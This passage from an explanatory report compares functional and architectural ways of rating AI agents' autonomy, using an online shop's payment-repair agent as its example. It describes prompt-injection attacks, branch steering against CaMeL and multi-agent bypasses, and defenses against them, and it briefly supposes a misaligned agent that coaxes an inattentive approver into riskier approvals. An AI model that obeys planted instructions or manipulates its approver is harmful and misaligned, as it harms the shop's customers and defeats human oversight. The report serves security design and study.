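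A scale can also sort actions by how much harm they could do instead of counting them. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts J3016 in this way for companies' information systems. At Level 3, the system carries out actions of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision and passes anything outside its domain to a human. At Level 4, it also carries out highly critical actions within a limited domain. The shop could rate edits to a test copy of its code as low in criticality and the release as high. The boundary between the two levels would then fall at the release, where the employee's decision matters most.

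According to the same model, carrying J3016 over to a new field is "not mechanical". The model replaces the car's operating domain with the conditions under which a company's policy is valid, and the car's safe stop with a return to an earlier stable state. The second substitution only partly fits the payment repair. The shop can restore yesterday's code in minutes, but that doesn't refund customers who paid the wrong price in the meantime.

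### An approver may not read

The employee can approve actions without properly reviewing them. Anthropic's figures on how often users accept permission prompts, and how rarely testers caught a dangerous command, suggest that this is common. In discussing Level 4, Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent such "meaningless rubber stamping". They add that a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, might exploit her inattention and gradually persuade her to approve riskier actions.

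A defender of functional levels can argue that an inattentive employee's role stays the same, as J3016 does for an inattentive driver. This keeps the classification stable and makes the employee's duty clear. If something goes wrong, it also helps establish that someone was supposed to check the release.

That answer is enough for the employee but not for someone who reads the level as a measure of risk. Feng and colleagues describe two agents that try to earn money and conclude that they pose similar risks, although the Level 5 agent succeeds alone and the Level 4 agent needs a simple approval from its user. ARC nevertheless puts every Level 5 agent, but not every Level 4 agent, in its highest risk tier. If an agent's other risk scores are moderate, a company could get it a lower tier by adding an approval button that nobody uses with care. The shop's agent would probably end up in the highest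 tier anyway, because ARC also gives a high score to agents whose mistakes could reach the public.

A functional level can correctly identify who must watch the agent without showing how well that person watches, and measuring how often humans step in doesn't fully solve this problem. *Defining AI Agents* lists a human intervention rate among its safety metrics, but if the employee never rejects a patch, either the patches are good or she isn't reading them. The company would have to plant a bad patch to find out which.

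### Design features inside functional scales

Critics can also point out that functional scales sometimes rely on architecture. To explain why levels matter, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast agents that "merely execute predefined workflows", which may need minimal oversight, with agents that act independently, which may need more rigorous checks. Whether a developer has set the order of steps in advance is part of the agent's architecture.

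The payment example shows how the contrast can mislead. The fixed workflow that releases its top-ranked patch only executes predefined steps, yet it changes what customers pay without asking anyone. Within this job it performs every task without oversight, which puts it at A.4 or A.5 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scale. If the company gave it minimal oversight because it is a workflow, the company would create the kind of "dangerous oversight gaps" that they designed the scale to prevent.

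A more charitable reading is that the contrast is about predictability. The company knows before each run which stages the fixed workflow will go through, whereas the single-loop agent might do something unexpected. That is a sensible reason to watch the loop more closely, but predictability is a separate matter from who makes the decisions. The contrast also appears only in the explanation. None of the definitions from A.0 to A.5 mentions a workflow, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could drop the contrast without changing any of the levels.

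Staufer and colleagues separated an agent's autonomy from how it is built. To enter their index, an agent had to be able to choose its own tools and make at least three tool calls by itself, both of which depend on how developers build it. But they listed the choice of tools under interaction with the environment and the three calls under the complexity of the agent's goals. They used the autonomy heading only for how far the agent could work without its user.

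## The case for classifying agents by how they are built

The online shop's fixed workflow is more predictable than its single-loop agent. Supporters of architectural scales want autonomy levels to reflect this difference, because it determines how much an engineer can check in advance.

The difference matters most for security. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as text in the same prompt, and it can mistake one for the other. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, planting instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page or a code file. If the shop's agent read such a file while repairing the payment code, it might follow the planted instructions and release harmful code. To rule this out, an engineer has to trace where text from outsiders can go inside the agent and check whether it can influence a sensitive tool, such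 as the one that releases code. Knowing whether the employee is an approver or an observer doesn't help with this.

### What an architectural scale can measure

An architectural scale needs a design feature that changes from level to level. One candidate is the control-flow graph, a diagram of the steps a program can take and the possible transitions between them. The scales from NVIDIA and Hugging Face, described below, both use control flow.

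Agents could also be classified by their components. Kharrat and van Leuken, who manage Salesforce's agent-building product Agentforce, come close to this with six levels of "agentic control". Level 1 is an agent without instructions, and the later levels are named after what developers add: instructions, grounding, variables, deterministic actions and finally a script. Judging by those names, developers constrain the model more at each level, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to most autonomy scales. Counting components wouldn't show this, because a new component can either free the model or restrict it.

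A scale could also rank agents by which layers developers have automated. An agent that only carries out a human's plan would rank below one that also has an automated planner. Shahriar and colleagues recorded the information such a scale would need. Their survey of 274 papers on agent security separated planner–executor designs from "monolithic" ones, in which one agent plans and acts in a single loop, and found that monolithic designs still predominate. But they defined their autonomy levels by human approval. A scale based on layers would also have to place single-loop agents, which can plan without a separate planner. Their level would depend on whether the scale treats planning as a task or as a component.

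### NVIDIA's four levels

The chipmaker NVIDIA also supplies software for building AI systems. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* presents a scale for engineers who need to work out how an attacker could manipulate a system. It counts inference calls, which are requests for a model to produce an output, and classifies how the system gets from one call to the next:

- **Level 0, inference API:** one user request leads to one call to one model.
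- **Level 1, deterministic system:** one request leads to several calls, possibly to different models, in a predetermined order. Neither the user's input nor a model's output can change the order.
- **Level 2, weakly autonomous system:** at fixed decision points, a model can determine whether or how to call a tool or make another inference call. The route can branch, but it never returns to an earlier point.
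- **Level 3, fully autonomous system:** a model freely decides whether, when and how to call tools or other models. It can revise its own plan and decides when to return control to the user.

The shop might have a system at each level. A model that summarises one error message is at Level 0. If the shop's code always sends that summary to a second model for translation, the system is at Level 1. A customer-service system is at Level 2 if a model reads each message and chooses whether to send it to the refunds or delivery branch. An agent that repeatedly chooses tools and decides when the job is finished is at Level 3.

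In NVIDIA's classification, a single-loop agent remains "fully autonomous" (Level 3) even if an employee must approve every tool call. NVIDIA suggests human approval as a security control for Levels 2 and 3. Under Feng and colleagues' scheme, by contrast, adding that approval changes the agent's level.

### Hugging Face's levels

Hugging Face hosts AI models and makes smolagents, a software library for building agents. *What are agents?*, part of the library's documentation, ranks systems by how much the model's output controls the program's flow. It describes this control as a continuous spectrum and marks points along it with stars.

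| Stars | Name | What the model's output controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow |
| 1 | Router | Which of two branches the program takes |
| 2 | Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs |
| 2 | Multi-step agent | Whether the program continues to another step |
| 3 | Multi-agent | Whether one agentic workflow starts another |
| 3 | Code agent | Actions the model writes as code, including new tools |

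NVIDIA considers the simple processor roughly equivalent to its Level 1 and the multi-step agent closely equivalent to its Level 3. But the stars don't mark the boundary that matters most to NVIDIA, because a program that lets a model choose one tool and then stops has two stars, as does an agent that can loop indefinitely.

Hugging Face has also changed its grading. The blog post *Agents, agents, better agents…* quotes an earlier version of the table, which had no row for code agents and gave the multi-step agent three stars. The multi-step agent later lost a star, although its design had not changed.

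In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two Hugging Face colleagues adapt the table into five levels. The top level is a model that creates and runs new code, and they argue that nobody should build such a system. They also add a column headed "Who's in control?" For a multi-step agent, humans decide which functions exist, and the system controls which ones it uses, when and how.

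That column makes the scale look functional, but the human in it is often the developer rather than the user. Mitchell and colleagues state that their levels correspond to less input from users and less code from developers. The payment agent shows that one can decrease without the other. The developer of the single-loop agent leaves the sequence of steps open, but an employee who approves each action can still stop any of them. The user has no control over the fixed workflow when it releases its own patch, even though the developer wrote the whole sequence.

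Their top level is also hard to apply to coding agents. All three builds of the payment agent write and run new code, if only to test it, so even the fixed workflow would belong at the top if the definition were read literally. Mitchell and colleagues probably mean code that changes what the agent itself can do, since elsewhere they specify code "beyond predefined constraints".

### Counting the paths

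NVIDIA justifies its boundaries by the number of paths through a system, where a path is one possible order of steps from start to finish. A fixed chain has one path. A system with three successive two-way choices has at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, and fewer if a choice can end the run early.

Now suppose a loop chooses among five tools at each of exactly ten steps, which gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible paths. If the agent can stop after any number of steps from one to ten, the total is 5 + 5² + … + 5¹⁰ = 12,207,030. Allowing an eleventh step would add 48,828,125, and without a limit on steps the number is infinite. These figures count only which tools are used and in what order, so opening a harmless file and opening one with planted instructions count as the same step.

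The count matters if, for example, the shop's code includes files from an outside library that an attacker might have altered. In the fixed workflow, the second stage sends file contents to the model, the third produces patches and the fifth releases one of them. The engineer can see from these stages that text from the library might influence the release. She can keep the library's files out of the second stage or require approval before the fifth. A Level 1 workflow can still be unsafe, but its fixed stages make the danger easy to find.

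At Level 2, the engineer can list the branches and examine those that contain untrusted data. The single-loop agent is harder to examine because the model might open a library file at any step and then call any tool. NVIDIA describes tracing untrusted data in such systems as "almost intractable" in general and recommends doing it during the run. Software marks the run as tainted when untrusted data enters, then blocks sensitive tools or asks a human to authorise them again. NVIDIA also recommends removing anything suspicious from the data when the agent retrieves it.

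The problem is somewhat smaller than the path count suggests. The engineer can tell that text from the library can influence the release without examining 9.8 million paths, because the loop allows any tool to follow any other. But the same is true of every other pair of tools, so she has no particular connection to remove. The loop is difficult to secure because text from one step can influence the model's choice of the next. A developer can remove that influence by having the model choose all the steps before it reads anything from outsiders.

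### Fixing the plan before reading the data

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide for developers, recommends a "plan-then-execute" design, in which the agent writes its whole plan before it reads untrusted data and can't change the plan afterwards. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the example of an assistant that has to email today's schedule to the user's boss. Its plan is to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. Instructions planted in a calendar entry could change the text of the email, but they couldn't add a step or change the recipient.

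CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends this design from a list of steps to a program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter sends the text to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
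4. The interpreter stores the value with a label that records where it came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees the value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter can check the labels against a security policy and refuse the call.

The first four steps provide what security researchers call control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) says an agent has this property if it can act only within a plan that depends on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may affect which of the plan's branches runs, but it can't add a new branch. This holds even if planted text completely fools the quarantined model. Training a model to ignore such text can make attacks fail more often, but it doesn't provide this guarantee.

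The fifth step addresses attacks on the values that go into a tool call, which control-flow integrity doesn't prevent. It can do little against a third kind of attack, "branch steering". In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this attack on agents that operate a computer through its screen. They used misleading page content to make the quarantined model report something false, and the program then took a branch that the privileged model had written for a legitimate purpose but that suited the attacker. Security policies are hard to apply here because the same click could close a notice or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen.

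### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without security policies, so their results show the benefit of the fixed plan alone. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks involving tools such as email and banking, by dividing the tools among several agents under a coordinating agent. They made 949 attacks on each of five models. When each agent used CaMeL, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 12.9 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

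The average depends heavily on two older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, so the measured benefit for the newest models was small. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark and doesn't show that the model would resist stronger ones. CaMeL's guarantee is most useful against untested attacks.

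CaMeL also makes agents complete fewer tasks. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional work to four specialists, it reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any results. Unlike an ordinary agent, it could not add a step that its privileged model had not anticipated, even when a result showed that the step was needed.

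A plan for operating a computer through its screen has to anticipate more. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, compared with 41.1 and 39.7 for their computer-use plans. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, their system solved 28.4 per cent of 109 tasks on the first attempt and 56.9 per cent within five. The second figure applies only if someone can tell which of the five attempts worked.

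Security policies can also block legitimate work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In a test by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks with its policies on and nobody attacking it. That test used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and had no undefended agent for comparison, so it doesn't show how many of the failures CaMeL caused.

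Garby and colleagues also point out that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its label tracking is sound, and they identify ways private information can escape it. These gaps affect the protection of data in the fifth step, but they don't by themselves allow an outsider to add a step to the program.

### A planner alone doesn't provide the guarantee

CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a system of several agents, even if each agent uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent got data from one agent and asked another to send a summary of it. They planted an instruction in the data. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinator's program inserted the summary into its message to the third agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, and its privileged model wrote a plan that included the attacker's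 step.

The paper also proves a more general result. Suppose a system contains more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, and users can ask its agents to pass results to one another. Then some request will let untrusted data influence the system's plan, even if every agent has control-flow integrity by itself. The paper's solution is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and to have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. With this change, no attack in the paper's benchmark succeeded, but task success on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

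Classifying an agent by its components can miss what protects it. The shop's planner–executor build has a separate planner, but that planner reads the executor's reports and revises the plan. Text planted in a code file could reach the planner through a report and change the next step. CaMeL's protection comes from restricting what its planner can read, and a list of components wouldn't include that restriction.

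### Placing the payment agents

The control-flow scales can place all three builds under either approval setting. The last row of the table adds a variant of the planner–executor build in which the planner can write any plan and the orchestration code then freezes it.

| Build | NVIDIA | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | Level 1 | No stars |
| Single-loop agent | Level 3 | Two stars, or three if it acts by writing code |
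| Planner–executor architecture that revises its plan | Level 3 | Three stars, if the executor is an agent itself |
| Planner–executor architecture with a frozen plan | No clear level | Three stars, if the planner writes the plan as code |

Strictly speaking, the fixed workflow has two paths, because it ends early if all twenty patches fail. But test results determine which path it takes, whereas Level 2 requires a model to make that choice.

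The frozen plan is harder to classify. It doesn't fit Level 1, where the order of steps can't depend on what a model produces, because a model produces the order. It doesn't fit Level 3 either, because the model can't freely revise the plan. Once the plan exists, it looks like Level 1 if its steps run in a straight line and Level 2 if they branch. If it contains a loop, its graph looks like Level 3, even though no outsider can add a step.

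One solution is to assign a level to each plan instead of to the whole system, much as J3016 assigns levels to features instead of cars. This suits NVIDIA's purpose, because an engineer can trace data through a finished plan. But nobody knows the level until the planner has finished the plan, which is too late for someone deciding whether to buy the system. NVIDIA also lists computer-use agents as an example of Level 3, but Foerster and colleagues built one that can't depart from its original plan.

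The star scale suits the frozen plan even less well. CaMeL's privileged model acts by writing code, so it gets three stars, the same as an agent that writes and runs new code after every web page it reads. Yet CaMeL is much better protected against attacks by outsiders. Neither scale distinguishes agents by whether the model makes its choices before or after it reads untrusted data, which matters more for these attacks than the shape of the graph.

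Software can check a frozen plan before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, which translates each CaMeL program into a model with a finite number of states and tests it against rules written in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. The shop might require that the agent never release code before running the tests:

AG(call_release ⇒ tests_called)

Here AG means "in every state on every path", so the rule requires that whenever the plan calls the release tool, it has already called the tests. It doesn't guarantee that the tests passed. If some path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT returns that path as a counterexample and prompts the privileged model to repair the plan. CaMeLoT represents each loop as a repeated choice between continuing and leaving, so its model of the plan stays finite however often the loop runs. This simplification can make it reject some safe plans.

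A plan can therefore be open to inspection even if it has loops, and a plan without loops can be too large to check by hand. An average plan from Foerster and colleagues has about 40 branches. Forty two-way choices made one after another would give up to 2⁴⁰ paths, or about 1.1 trillion. If each choice were instead a fallback inside the previous one, there would be only 41 paths. A Level 2 system always has a finite number of paths, but an engineer may still need software to examine them.

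Freezing the plan would make the payment agent less useful. The agent would run the invoice check only if the planner had included it before anyone opened the code. Otherwise, the agent might break the invoices or, if an invoice test failed, stop without releasing the repair.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a different compromise for coding agents. A quarantined model would convert outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted description of the available functions, in which names might be limited to 30 characters. The coding model would see only this description. The conversion would probably remove planted instructions, but it would also remove the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

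### Does a higher level mean more risk?

NVIDIA writes of its own scale that "increasing autonomy levels do not inherently represent increasing risk." It attributes most of the risk to the tools. A Level 3 agent with no sensitive tools may be fairly safe if someone checks its output before using it, and so may a Level 1 system with a sensitive tool that untrusted data can't reach. For example, a fixed workflow that releases its own patch to the shop's code can charge a customer the wrong price, while a single-loop agent that can edit only a test copy can't.

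Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people increase as users give up control. They review products, research and the values at stake, but don't measure how often systems at each level of autonomy cause harm. Their argument is strongest when systems have similar tools. If two agents can both release code, the one that can also choose its own steps has more ways to go wrong.

A defender of architectural levels can accept NVIDIA's caveat, because functional levels don't measure risk by themselves either. The unsupervised agent with only a calculator is at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. NVIDIA's level only shows how hard it will be to trace untrusted data and which controls are practical. At Level 1, an engineer can trace the data by hand and reorder the steps, but at Level 3 she usually needs software that tracks it during the run. This helps the engineer, but it is weaker support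 for calling the scale a measure of autonomy, since the employee could have any role at either level.

### Can limits on the tools replace the levels?

A critic may also doubt that the engineer needs to know the paths. The shop could program its release tool to refuse any patch unless the tests have passed and a human has approved it. This limit would work for all three builds, and nobody would have to know how the agent arrived at the release.

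Garby and colleagues provide some evidence for this approach. They designed a programming language in which every value carries a label, and each sensitive tool can check the labels before it acts. They proved that the language tracks the labels soundly for any program written in it, including an agent that generates and runs its own code. Their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It also completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off. AgentDojo has only 16 banking tasks, so these results may not carry over to jobs like code repair.

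Checks at individual tools can't easily enforce something that must happen later. If the shop requires a report after every release, a check at the release tool runs too early to confirm that the agent writes one. Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven unsafe plans for handling security alerts, several of which left out or misplaced a required step. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL that checked individual calls caught one. The team chose rules that go beyond what such checks can express, so the result shows that the limitation exists but not how often it matters.

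The other limitation applies when an agent keeps everything in one conversation. After the single-loop agent reads one file from the outside library, all its later choices may depend on that file, so a strict check would block every release or send it to a human. Garby and colleagues avoid this by letting a program open a separate conversation for untrusted text and discard it afterwards. They don't require a fixed architecture like CaMeL's, but the developer must still decide which conversation receives which text.

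## The case for a functional level with an architectural record

Under a third position in the dispute, the company publishes an autonomy level and keeps a separate architectural record. The level describes for users how they and the agent divide the work. The employee who supervises the payment repair can use it to find out whether the agent will wait for her. The record describes how engineers built one version of the agent. The engineer who secures that version needs it to trace where text from outsiders can go.

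The level comes unchanged from the functional scales. The record covers the same subject as the control-flow scales, but because it doesn't have to rank anything, it can include facts that don't fit on those scales, such as whether a planner ever reads untrusted data. Cihon and colleagues, by contrast, combine functional and architectural features in one taxonomy.

The record also helps people check the level. Suppose the company tells the employee that she approves every edit. This is true only if the orchestration code holds each edit until she answers and then applies the same edit she saw. According to *ASTELD*, the command on the approval screen could differ from the command that ran in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. A description of the user's role wouldn't reveal this flaw, but an engineer who knew how the approval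 mechanism worked could look for it.

### Capability and permission

Two proposals from 2026 split the autonomy label, though not exactly into function and architecture. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by staff of the oil company ExxonMobil, uses one five-level scale for what an agent can do and another for what the company allows it to do.

| Level | Capability: what the agent can do | Permission: what the agent may do |
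|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when someone calls it | Carry out one bounded task when a human calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help a human decide | Give advice, while humans carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a human defines | Carry out a workflow under supervision, if a human approves its actions or the company can reverse them or limit the damage |
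| 4 | Work out and complete an open-ended workflow from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring it and adapting | Make decisions alone, within policies that humans set beforehand |

Reviewers assess capability first, and the result caps the permission level. For example, an agent with Level 3 capability can receive permission Level 1, 2 or 3. The cap allows only 15 of the 25 pairs of capability and permission levels. The reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable and lower the permission level until it is. If the risk is too high even at Level 1, the company has to redesign the agent.

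ExxonMobil applied the scales to two systems it had already deployed. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervisor agent takes a request and has one specialist agent locate the gap, another diagnose the cause and a third start the repair. The reviewers rated the system's capability at Level 4 but allowed it to run only at Level 3, because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt other systems that use the data. The company could also run it at Level 2, with humans doing the repairs, without reassessing its capability.

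The other system answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells. It has Level 3 capability but only Level 2 permission, partly because nobody can undo a mistake about the size of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

The permission scale is functional, since each level describes what the agent and the humans do. The capability scale is meant to be functional too. The paper argues that levels should depend on observable behaviour, because levels that depend on architectural details go out of date. But it rates the wells system below the drilling system partly because of control flow, since the wells supervisor follows an established workflow and sends each question to one specialist. Control flow may be good evidence of what the system can do, but a reviewer who looked only at the system's answers might have rated it differently. The paper leaves for future work the question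 of how much reviewers' judgements vary.

So the second scale isn't an architectural record. The paper's list of controls on the drilling system comes closer. It includes a cap on how often the system can loop, an audit log that nobody can alter, and a mechanism that carries the user's identity through the supervisor to each tool. These controls help keep the system at Level 3. If an engineer removed the cap on loops, the company might not change the system's rating on either scale, and only a description of how the system is built would show the difference.

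### ASTELD's six axes

ASTELD classifies whole agent platforms on six axes. These cover architecture much more than function, which has only one axis.

| Axis | Categories | Kind | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture pattern | One long-running process; visual workflow; library of components; graph-based runtime; event-driven group of agents | Architectural | One long-running process |
| Security posture | Minimal; reactive; framework-level; enterprise-grade | Mostly architectural | Reactive |
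| Tool integration | Fixed at setup; plugin marketplace; standard protocol; large set of ready-made connectors | Architectural | Plugin marketplace |
| Execution paradigm | Single-agent loop; conversation among agents; graph with stored state; event-driven pipeline | Architectural | Single-agent loop |
| Level of autonomy | L1, user instructs every action; L2, user approves every action; L3, agent acts within a set scope; L4, agent completes complex goals; L5, agent runs without oversight | Functional | L2 by design, often L4 in use |
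| Deployment topology | User's device; user's server; vendor's cloud; inside another application | Architectural, in a broad sense | User's device |

The security axis is mixed because its reactive category includes approval prompts, which also affect the user's role. The deployment axis describes where the software runs. This isn't part of the control flow, but a record should include it.

OpenClaw's split autonomy level is a good argument for keeping the axes separate. Its makers designed it to ask before each action, but it has an "allow always" option. ASTELD cites a Microsoft security assessment for the finding that most users choose that option, although the note under its main table has "many" instead of "most". Choosing it moves OpenClaw from L2 to L4 but leaves its categories on the other five axes unchanged. These users are using a setting that the makers provided, so they are more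 like a driver who switches to another feature of the same car than one who neglects to watch the road.

Systems with different architectures can also share an autonomy level. ASTELD places three of its eight platforms, CrewAI, n8n and Dify, at L3. CrewAI is a library for building groups of agents that talk to one another, while n8n and Dify run visual workflows. A buyer who knew only the autonomy level couldn't tell them apart. ASTELD also describes eleven of the projects that developers derived from OpenClaw. It lists changes such as Tencent's switch to a visual workflow with enterprise-grade security, but none to the autonomy level, although the descriptions are brief and may omit some changes.

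The evidence for six separate axes is weaker. All eight platforms receive different profiles, which ASTELD counts as a success, but n8n and Dify differ only in how they connect to tools. Architecture and execution also tend to go together. Both platforms that consist of one long-running process use a single-agent loop, and n8n and Dify both use an event-driven pipeline. Eight platforms are too few to show whether these pairings are necessary or just common, but the six axes don't seem to be fully independent.

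### How the car industry checks the build

Supporters of the two-part scheme can point to driving, where J3016 defines the levels of automation and other instruments cover the car's design and the maker's processes.

ISO 26262 is an international standard on the functional safety of road vehicles. It covers harm caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. These ratings determine how strict the hardware and software requirements must be.

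UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the maker to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The maker can choose the technology but must justify the choice.

Regulators have added audits to vehicle testing. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, requires the authority that approves a vehicle type to both test the vehicle and audit the manufacturer's processes for managing safety. China's new mandatory standards also require more than vehicle tests.

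The level still affects these checks. Suppose a fault makes a car drift out of its lane. At Level 2 the driver is supposed to be watching and may steer back in time, but at Level 4 she may be asleep. Because the fault is harder for her to control at Level 4, an engineer following ISO 26262 may have to design the same component to a stricter standard. An assessor needs to know both the level and the build to judge whether the design is good enough.

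The precedent only partly matches the proposal for agents, because these instruments require analyses, arguments and working processes, not just a description of the car's architecture. A safety case for the payment agent might include the argument that no patch can reach the live shop without approval. The architectural record would supply some of the evidence, but somebody would still have to make the argument and test it. AI agents also don't generally need approval from a public authority before they go on sale, so the shop might have nobody to submit the case to.

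### What official schemes ask for

Official bodies have not settled on the two-part scheme. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on standards for AI agents. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* commits the agency to supporting industry standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. The announcement does not mention autonomy levels or architectural descriptions, but NIST promised to issue guidelines later.

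Two ISO and IEC projects deal with AI systems in general. ISO/IEC 42102 is a taxonomy of AI systems' methods and capabilities, so it partly covers both architecture and function. The responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), proposed to publish it in April 2027. ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of the information people need for an AI system to be transparent, which is closer to a record than to a level. The OECD's four-level scale is purely functional.

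Singapore's guidance comes closest to asking for both a functional level and an architectural record. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is for organisations that deploy agents. Compliance is voluntary, according to *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, Conventus Law's summary of the first version.

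For function, IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, adapted from Feng and colleagues, in which the human operates, collaborates, approves or observes. It drops their consultant role. For architecture, it lists eight components of an agent, including its model, memory, tools, controls and logs, and three ways to arrange several agents: in sequence, under a supervisor, or as a "swarm" whose members hand work to one another. IMDA wants organisations to consider both function and architecture when they assess risk, but it doesn't turn them into a public level and an accompanying record.

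IMDA also separates an agent's "action-space", meaning the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, but it still treats architecture as part of autonomy. In its coding example, an agent has less autonomy if a human approves each step "and/or" if it follows a fixed procedure. Human approval and fixed procedure need separate entries, because the shop's fixed workflow can run without anyone's approval.

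A case study that IMDA includes makes the same separation in practice. Dayos, a company that sells business automation, uses an agent to handle its own staff's requests for IT help:

- For about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, the agent proposes a solution and the person who asked confirms it. No engineer takes part, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- For about 30 per cent, the agent investigates in a longer loop, checking logs and connected systems, but an engineer must approve the repair.
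- For the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes, the agent does nothing.

The more open-ended loop gets closer supervision, so ranking the agent by control flow would give readers little idea of who has to supervise it. Dayos would need a separate functional entry for each kind of request, but one architectural record could describe the whole system. The account comes from a company that sells the product, so it is better evidence that a business can organise work this way than that doing so is safe.

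### A two-part record for the payment agent

Suppose version 7 of the shop's single-loop agent is running with approval switched on. Its two-part record might contain these entries:

| Part | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Public level | Job | Repair failing payment tests and release the repair to the live shop |
| Public level | Level | Approver, Level 4 on the scale of Feng and colleagues |
| Public level | User's duty | Read each edit and each release, and accept or reject it before it takes effect |
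| Architectural record | Control flow | Single loop in which the model chooses every step, with a limit of 60 tool calls |
| Architectural record | Model | Name and exact version |
| Architectural record | Tools | Search and read files, run tests, edit code, release code |
| Architectural record | Approval mechanism | The orchestration code holds edits and releases, then applies exactly what the employee accepted. An administrator can switch approval off |
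| Architectural record | Outside text | Files from an outside library can enter the prompt, and no software tracks their influence on later steps |
| Architectural record | Log | Every tool call and approval, with the time the employee took to answer |
| Architectural record | Recovery | Staff can restore the earlier code in minutes but must refund customers by hand |

The public part has to include the name of the scale as well as the level number. The same arrangement is Level 4 for Feng and colleagues, permission Level 3 at ExxonMobil and L2 in ASTELD, because the three scales place human approval at different levels.

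Some changes to the agent affect only one part:

| Change | Effect on the level | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator switches approval off | Approver becomes observer | None, since the record already includes the switch |
| The company replaces the loop with a planner and an executor but keeps the approvals | None | New control flow and new routes for outside text |
| The company installs a newer model | None | New model version |
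| The company adds an editor in which the employee and the agent can take over each other's unfinished work | Approver becomes collaborator | New tool, and the employee's edits now enter the prompt |
| The employee starts accepting patches without reading them | None | None |

The new model may behave differently even though it has the same tools and the employee has the same role. The company should therefore test the agent again when an entry in the record changes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* calls for reassessment when an agent's capabilities, tools or deployment change, and IMDA advises companies to decide in advance which changes will trigger a review.

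The employee who stops reading is a harder case because both parts of the record remain accurate. IMDA recommends monitoring how often humans override an agent and how quickly they respond. If the log shows that the employee approves 200-line patches in two seconds, the company has good reason to think she isn't reviewing them. A two-part record helps here only if someone designed the log to collect this evidence and someone checks it.

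### Is the scheme too complicated?

The obvious objection is that people want one number. ASTELD's categories allow 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 6,400 profiles, and more if a platform can receive two values on an axis. This is a practical concern for ExxonMobil's staff, whose reviews include lawyers and risk managers as well as engineers. The paper warns that people may apply a complicated scheme inconsistently or ignore it.

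The two-part scheme avoids much of this difficulty because its parts have different readers. The employee needs only the level and the description of her duty, which fit on a label. The engineer reads the record, most of which she would have to find out anyway.

A company also doesn't have to write an equally detailed record for every agent. In another of IMDA's case studies, the drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels go through a light review, while those at higher levels may need an architecture review and testing. MSD's levels combine human oversight with the scope of the agent's actions and data, so they aren't purely functional. But the method would work with functional levels too, as long as the company also asked for a detailed record for closely supervised agents with dangerous tools.

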